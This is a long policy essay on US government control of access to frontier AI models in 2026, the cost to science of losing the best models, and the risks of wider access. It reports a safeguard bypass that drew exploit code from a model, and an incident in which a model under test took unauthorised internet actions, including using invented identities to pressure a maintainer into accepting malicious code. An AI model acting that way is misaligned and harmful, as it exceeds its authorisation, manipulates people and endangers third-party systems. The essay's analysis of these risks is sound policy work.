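The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and public authorities get security tools, including these models where appropriate. This is the clearest attempt to widen access. Anthropic chose its early Mythos users partly by how many people an attack on them would harm, so a small-town bank would not have been chosen.

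Inspecting a model can be hard to separate from using it. An agency that tests whether a model can find flaws in a popular operating system ends up with a list of flaws, which it could send to the manufacturer or keep for spying. The order leaves limits on use to be set in agreements with developers, and RUSI asks whether the government's access would be limited to the ability being tested or open-ended.

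Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal website, argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorising it. But the statement applies only to Section 3, and the order leaves intact agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

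### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Project Glasswing members. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

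The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

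Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also saw no factual basis for the ban and said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" did, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that NSA reviewers had raised concerns too. The reviewers may have known something they couldn't publish, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

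Lutnick relied on export-control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of the law unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. On that view, a Canadian who asks Claude a question receives an answer but no technology. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence might exploit the models, but no precedent for a rule covering every foreigner regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

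The table shows who could use the models after each of the government's decisions.

| Date | Decision | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Some trusted partners exempt from the Mythos 5 rule | Approved US organisations; Fable 5 stayed offline |
| 26 June | Request to OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers |
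| 30 June | Controls on both Anthropic models lifted | Fable 5: the public, from 1 July. Mythos 5: approved US organisations |
| 8 July | Approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | The public, once OpenAI launched it |

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable. That order made sense as a way to help defenders, but the public lost Fable for 18 days over a weakness in safeguards that were much stronger than those on Mythos.

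To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary users regained the model, but the new filter stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government came out of the dispute with more access than before, because Anthropic promised it earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

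### Government approval of users

OpenAI received no directive, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", but complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. It also had good reason not to refuse, since the government had shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival two weeks earlier.

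The White House had tried to influence who got access before. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120. It cited security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

By July the administration reportedly wanted a formal role. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Quartz (2026), relaying CNBC's report, described a new programme called Gold Eagle, under which a central government body would have to approve each partner in a new model's launch. The requirement would cover both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent for its cybersecurity model. A White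 House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. This does not rule out government control over early access, because a government can let a company release a model and still choose who gets it first.

The government's role seems to have shrunk since then, at least for Mythos. Since October, Anthropic has reviewed applications with the government only for the highest level of its Cyber Verification Program.

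### The framework of August

Officials finished the voluntary framework called for in the order by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). But Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), one lobbyist said that a scheme based on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models.

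In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read it were large, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called trusted-partner status perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies had no clear explanation of how to get it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments.

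This secrecy defeats much of the order's purpose for small organisations. The manager of a rural hospital doesn't know whether the hospital qualifies, whom to ask or what evidence to send. Anthropic's own scheme has faults, but applicants can find out how to apply.

The government's most recent steps deal with how AI companies' safety is checked rather than who can use their models. In late September six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the voluntary safety accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* described it as "morally binding". On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards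 for those controls in place, and it should aim to have held a review by an independent committee of its board.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for blacklisting Anthropic, is a vice-chair of the task force behind the deadlines, so Anthropic has a reason to be careful about refusing a voluntary request.

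### What a nationality ban means for universities

In export law, a "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The June directive applied this idea to chatbot use. Such a rule would affect American universities more than most employers, because people on temporary visas have for years earned more than half of the country's computer science doctorates.

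A laboratory might have an American professor, two American students, a Canadian postdoctoral researcher and four students from India and China. If the group has one account that runs experiments overnight, it would have to keep five of its eight members from using that account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the directive required customers to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. A university would also have to know each person's immigration status, since export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. Many laboratories would probably give up the model instead of splitting the group.

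American export rules exempt most results of research that scientists intend to publish, and universities usually rely on this exemption when they employ foreign researchers. The exemption probably wouldn't help with access to frontier models, because it covers a laboratory's findings, not a controlled tool that a company supplies.

Because Anthropic cut everyone off in June, universities didn't have to sort their staff by nationality. They might have to under the next ban if developers start checking nationality in advance. A ban could also affect scientists abroad who rely on American companies' academic programmes. OpenAI had given free accounts to researchers in 33 countries by November, and a similar order against OpenAI would cut off all of them except those whom American law doesn't count as foreign.

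The government could design a narrower rule. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted approved partners and their foreign employees. The government could likewise approve universities and let each one control who logs in. A rule that barred only nationals of particular countries would spare Canadians, but would still exclude many of the Chinese students who do much of the work in American AI laboratories.

### Allied governments

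The directive made no exception for allies. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under the directive its foreign staff would have needed a licence to keep using the model. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic had announced a plan to offer Mythos to more organisations abroad. It had also made an offer to ENISA. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

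Allied governments had little influence over any of this. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian less than a week after the directive, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. The EU's power to inspect models, which took effect in August, offers little protection either. A future American directive could forbid a developer to give the European Commission the access that EU law requires, and the developer would then have to disobey either the US or the EU.

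These events strengthened the argument for home-grown models. RUSI describes an EU package to develop European AI tools and infrastructure, and a British industrial group, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Latin America has a regional model, Latam-GPT, and Singapore is building its national programme on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models.

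Few of these projects are likely to replace the best American models. The money Britain has promised for public AI computing by 2030 might pay for only one frontier training run. A more realistic way to guard against losing access is to keep good open-weight models on domestic computers, where the American government can't cut them off. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, restrictions meant to protect American security may push allies towards China, the country that worries American officials most.

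### The administration's case

The administration can point to Anthropic's own warnings. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". If a company describes its product in roughly those terms, officials can hardly leave the whole decision to it. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

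The best argument for this kind of power is that wrongly withdrawing a model deprives people of a useful tool for a few weeks, while wrongly leaving it available might let criminals shut down hospitals, which nobody can undo. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, much faster than a hearing would have allowed. A government can also coordinate defenders better than any one company can. The order creates a clearinghouse to keep participants from duplicating scans and to decide which repairs are most urgent.

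This argument supports a short emergency stop. It is a much weaker defence of letting the government choose a company's customers after the emergency, or of keeping the procedure secret. Some of Trump's allies also disagreed with the restrictions. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the alarm, but after the GPT-5.6 restrictions he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

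### The critics and their safeguards

Critics on both left and right say that the government created a licensing system without admitting it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made this argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes it most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It objects mainly that secret power invites abuse. For example, the White House could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, exclude the Democratic National Committee and tell nobody. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to find out if it did.

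The Center wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction, let courts review it, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn it. Disclosure would probably achieve the most. In June, Anthropic had to infer the government's concern from conversations. A written reason would have let the company reply with its test results on the first day instead of negotiating.

Court review would have helped less with the June ban, which lasted only 18 days. Even a quick ruling, Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon's designation, came 17 days after the company sued. Review would matter more for restrictions that last for months. Officials who expect to defend a decision in court may also prepare it more carefully. An override by Congress would be harder to use, since the president could normally veto it.

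RUSI wants governments and companies to publish shared criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. Officials can reasonably keep their test questions secret, but they could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to challenge it. RUSI also asks whether 30 days is the minimum needed for a security review or just the period the government and companies could agree on.

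Tech Policy Press proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. This would stop officials from extending a temporary restriction indefinitely. But understaffed testers could miss the deadline, as they could under OpenAI's June proposal, so officials would need a way to ask a court for more time.

In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that restrictions can work for long. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind closed ones. By that estimate, anyone could download a model as capable as April's Mythos Preview by January 2027. The August framework reportedly does not restrict open models. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but wants governments to spend more of their effort on repairing weak systems.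 The order assigns much of that work, including help for rural hospitals and community banks, to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The administration has proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by $700 million.

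## How much science loses without the best models

The June controls cut off universities' access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, but scientists could keep using older models. A legal right to the newest model helps scientists only as far as that model improves on the ones they could use anyway. Most studies compare research done with AI to research done without it, so their figures overstate what scientists lose by working with the second-best model. The loss also differs between scientists who use models as tools and those who study AI itself.

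### Mathematical results inside and outside the developers

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because others can check a proof and its authors often name the model they used. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an internal model that began training on 28 August 2026 had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger batch of results from an internal model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, put the number at 372. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless P = NP.

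In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP differ, which answered an algebraic version of the P versus NP question that had been open since the 1970s.

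University researchers also got major results with a model that OpenAI had released. Also on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It settled a problem that had been open for decades, because it uses no randomness and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

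By the end of the month, Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Maryland, had cited that result in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra helped with the proofs. The paper's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point to all others in a network of n points and m two-way links. Its expected running time is proportional to m + n log log log n, compared with m + n log n for a classic method from the 1980s. For a billion points, log n is about 30 and log log log n is about 2.3.

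The academics' November papers came about nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed what its internal model could do. By then the company had got to many of the most famous problems first. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, outsiders didn't need the skill of OpenAI's mathematicians to get those results, because a professor could have typed the same prompt. The comparison is rough, since GPT-6.2 Astra may not be the same model as OpenAI's internal one, and one prompt can start an expensive computation.

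This delay hurt individual mathematicians more than the field, because anyone can use a theorem once a company publishes it. OpenAI's Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, so anyone still working on the conjecture may have spent another 13 days on a solved problem. Academics also lose credit, which decides who gets jobs. DeepTech describes an Italian mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years and rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time as Alpöge's announcement.

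Outsiders need good models even to read what the developers publish. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that OpenAI's paper was "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked Astra to piece together one of the main claims from statements scattered across the paper. When Aaronson wrote about the October proofs, almost nobody understood any of them yet.

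Developers also choose which problems to attempt, and have an obvious reason to prefer famous ones. A question that matters to only a dozen specialists may go unanswered unless one of them can run a strong model. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) describes using AI to prove and formalise new theorems. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Mathematicians therefore lose a lot without access to a strong model, but much less if they only have to wait a couple of months for it.

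### What other scientists gain

A better model helps less in fields that depend on experiments. Suppose a biologist spends 60 per cent of a project on laboratory work that no model can speed up. Switching from a model that makes everything else three times faster to one that makes it ten times faster would make the biologist only 15 per cent faster overall. The same switch would make a mathematician who spends 5 per cent of the time on things no model can speed up 2.5 times faster.

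Scientists have begun to notice this limit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 44 per cent said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Spending a quarter of seven saved hours on checks leaves about five. The respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and Google has a commercial interest because it sells the Gemini models.

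*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is OpenAI's study of scientists in its free academic programme. It analysed 580,186 messages that 1,819 of them sent between 20 August and 22 September, and surveyed 251 participants. On average, those surveyed estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, and that programming would take nearly three times as long.

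Almost 98 per cent also expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, a figure that OpenAI featured prominently. Respondents made this forecast by imagining an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimating how much sooner it would come with AI.

The messages are a better guide than the forecasts to what scientists need. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, and requests for AI to carry out a whole piece of research on its own only 0.4 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). A scientist who wants a summary of a paper or a clearer paragraph probably loses little by using last year's model, though the few who want a model to do research alone could lose much more.

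All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor, and the company published its summary on the day it expanded the programme. The participants had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were more likely than most scientists to be AI enthusiasts. Software sorted the messages, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the categories by reading the messages. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

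A 2025 experiment by METR supports Glynn's suspicion. METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment shows how wrong people can be about how much AI helps them.

Independent studies have mostly counted papers. In 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million preprints, most of them written before the middle of 2024, for signs of AI-written text. Scientists who seemed to have started using AI posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over half more in biology and the social sciences. Models as good as the ones they used are now available to anyone almost free. This is good evidence that older models provide much of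 the help scientists want with writing.

Publishing more papers does not necessarily produce more knowledge. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but clustered around fewer topics, according to a *Nature* study reported in Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026). The study's definition of AI includes machine learning tools much older than chatbots, and the difference in output may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. Neither study compares scientists who had the best model of the day with those who had the next best.

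Many scientists don't yet use AI tools they can already buy. In early 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that more than 80 per cent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). Training in existing tools would probably help those who haven't adopted agents more than early access to new ones.

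Usage records can also understate a loss. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Scientists used it most for tasks it already did well and less for the problems they considered hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). If a stronger model could solve some of those problems, scientists without it would be missing those solutions, and the loss wouldn't show in their current usage.

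### The survey of early-career mathematicians

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. The three MIT researchers had meant to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread. About 70 per cent of the 268 said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, and all before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

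Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reads the answers as a sign that mathematics is dying. The answers are weak evidence about access to models. A student may think of leaving because a company can solve the problem in her thesis, or because nobody will value her proofs once a machine can write them. Giving her the company's best model would not necessarily help with either worry, and it might make the second worse.

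DeepTech reports that more than 60 per cent of respondents paid for AI subscriptions themselves, though over half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so. About 17 per cent, or some 46 people, spent $200 a month ($2,400 a year) on ChatGPT Pro, often out of a student's stipend and mostly for fear of falling behind. A department could buy the same plan for 50 young researchers for $120,000 a year. This part of the problem needs funding, since OpenAI already sells Pro to anyone who can pay.

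### The gap in computing power

People who study AI have a stronger claim, because they often cannot buy what they need. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry had come to dominate the field. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

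In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams made up only of academics had become rarer in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Academics had turned to studying open models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues warned that this shift would leave influential closed models with less independent scrutiny. The trend doesn't prove that a lack of chips drove academics away, since some may have found other questions more interesting or left for better pay.

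In another 2024 study, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. But the team also found that academics could do more than many assumed. The developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, had trained it on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how to train it on four chips in 18 days, or 72 chip-days instead of 192.

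Universities working alone now train almost none of the most notable models, but the newest broad study of published research found no strong link between how much computing power a paper used and whether its authors worked in universities or companies. The 2025 study, by Yuexing Hao and colleagues, reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations. Published papers leave out the projects that people gave up for lack of chips, so the study probably understates how much research is lost to a lack of computing power.

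Some questions about frontier models are too expensive for any university to answer. To learn how one kind of training data affects such a model, a researcher might have to train it twice, with and without the data. At Grok 4's estimated training cost, both runs together would come to nearly $1 billion. Researchers can get a tentative answer from smaller models, but only the developer can confirm it.

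Academics also can't measure how much AI speeds up the work of the people who build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, though the company cautioned that overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggest. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own records, and a university group can't check the speedup by buying a subscription. Forecasts of how far insiders will pull ahead depend on how large it is.

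### Why closed models spoil replication

A company can withdraw a closed model while researchers are still studying it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton counted around 100 academic papers that had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its programme for researchers. If it hadn't, other scientists could no longer have repeated the experiments in those papers.

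A model can also change while keeping its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. The March 2023 version got 84 per cent right and the June version 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that its abilities might not have. Outsiders could not examine what OpenAI had altered to settle the question. A psychologist who began a six-month study with GPT-4 that March would have compared answers from two versions, perhaps without knowing it.

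Developers now often offer dated versions that stay fixed, but they retire those too. Outsiders also can't tell whether a model has seen the test questions. Simone Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers on OpenAI's models in 2024 and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to the models. Most of this happened when researchers typed the items into ChatGPT at a time when OpenAI could use such conversations for training. Only someone with the training data could be sure whether a high score on one of these benchmarks reflects reasoning or memory.

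Replicating a study requires an old model to stay unchanged and available, which is a much smaller demand than equal access to the models a developer's staff use. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes replication possible in principle, but outsiders would still need permission to run the retired models.

### What researchers can do with less

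Falling prices also reduce the loss. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, an analysis that costs $3,750 today will cost about $290 in a year. A chemist whose project lasts five years can often wait. Waiting is worse for someone trying to finish first, such as a mathematician competing with a developer, or for a safety researcher whose findings would come too late to affect a release.

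Much good research on AI has come from small models. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between answers. They tested it on models with up to about 6 billion parameters, and companies such as Meta then used it on far larger ones. In 2025 another Stanford-led group trained an open-weight Chinese model on 1,000 worked examples, after which it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

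That second project still depended on a frontier developer, because one of Google's Gemini models wrote the reasoning in the worked examples. The group needed only the model's text, including its reasoning. Many developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so a group repeating the method with a newer closed model might be unable to get the most useful part of the output.

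## Whether access can be widened without leaking secrets or dangerous abilities

Developers hide their models' reasoning partly to stop rivals from training on it, as the Stanford-led group trained on Gemini's. They also object more broadly to any legal right of access, arguing that each new user is another way for a model, its secrets or its dangerous abilities to get out. The risk depends on what the user can do. A mathematician with an ordinary account can't copy the weights, and an auditor who only reads board minutes in a locked room gets no access to the model's dangerous abilities.

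| Access | Main added risk | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary querying | A rival trains its own model on the answers | Limits on volume and detection of fake accounts |
| Versions without safeguards | A user, a thief or the model itself does harm | Vetting, live monitoring and restricted networks |
| Probabilities and fine-tuning | Outsiders learn about the model's design or how to defeat its filters | A controlled interface |
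| Full internals | Outsiders reconstruct parts of the model | Work on the developer's servers or premises |
| Company records | Trade secrets reach a competitor | Reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and redaction |
| A copy of the weights | Permanent loss of control | Keeping the weights on the developer's machines |

### Misuse and stolen accounts

The obvious danger of sharing a model version without safeguards is that an approved user could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator's notes could be dangerous, because a list of requests that got past a developer's filters would save a criminal a lot of work.

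Identity checks deter misuse by making culprits easier to trace. But they can't show what someone intends, or whether a thief is using a researcher's account. They also take time and tend to shut out people who have no employer to vouch for them.

The risk of theft grows with the number of accounts. Suppose 5,000 employees, contractors and partners can already use a restricted model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year. The developer should expect five stolen accounts a year. Admitting 50 outside evaluators would raise that to 5.05, or to 5.5 if the evaluators were ten times as careless. Admitting 10,000 researchers, as Kokotajlo once suggested, would raise it to 15. The risk of theft is therefore a much stronger objection to mass access than to access for a few dozen evaluators, at least if both groups get the same version of the model.

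Developers can limit the damage from a stolen account by making accounts expire automatically and restricting each one to the functions its owner needs. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already do both. But a researcher who finds something unexpected may have to ask for more access before following it up, and the developer could refuse.

### Harm caused by the model during a test

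An approved tester can also do harm by accident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents running on several models attempted a hacking challenge, over 122 runs in total. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see what the models could do at their best. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

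In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. Anthropic later called the model's behaviour severe, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

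The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. It has since begun adding tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These controls make a test safer but can also make it less realistic, since a human attacker would have the whole internet available.

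Developers have made the same mistake. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude models got into a real company's production database, scanned about 9,000 targets, and published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without permission. Keeping tests inside the company would not have prevented this kind of accident. Developers probably run far more such tests than outsiders do, so these counts don't show who is more careful.

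### Distillation

Developers routinely make cheap versions of their own models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, but they object when competitors do this without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked fairly ordinary on their own.

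The accusation matters for academics because of how the companies gained access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on all three. It also looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, a pattern that a good deal of honest research shares. A psychologist who puts 50,000 versions of the same question to Claude could look more suspicious than any single account in a distillation campaign.

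In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint warning about the practice. MeriTalk reports that they accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Meta trained even its small Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so a few billion can refine a model but can't replace the rest of its training.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to industry. Distillation can pass on selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside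 better engineering, algorithms and data, but neither side's evidence is public.

Universities also train models on the outputs of commercial ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume that an academic project is harmless to its business. Volume limits and a contract that bans training competing models would help, but a contract is hard to enforce in another country.

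Still, the risk of distillation is a weak argument against a right of access for vetted evaluators, because distillation requires only the queries that any customer can buy. Excluding 100 evaluators would not stop someone from distilling a model through 24,000 fake accounts. The risk is a stronger argument against giving large numbers of people unlimited access to a model's raw reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models.

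Defences against distillation can also hinder research. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began to stop users from editing a conversation's history. Researchers need to make such edits to test whether a model will notice a mistake planted in its earlier reasoning. Anthropic could exempt vetted researchers at little risk if it capped their usage.

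### Trade secrets and theft of the weights

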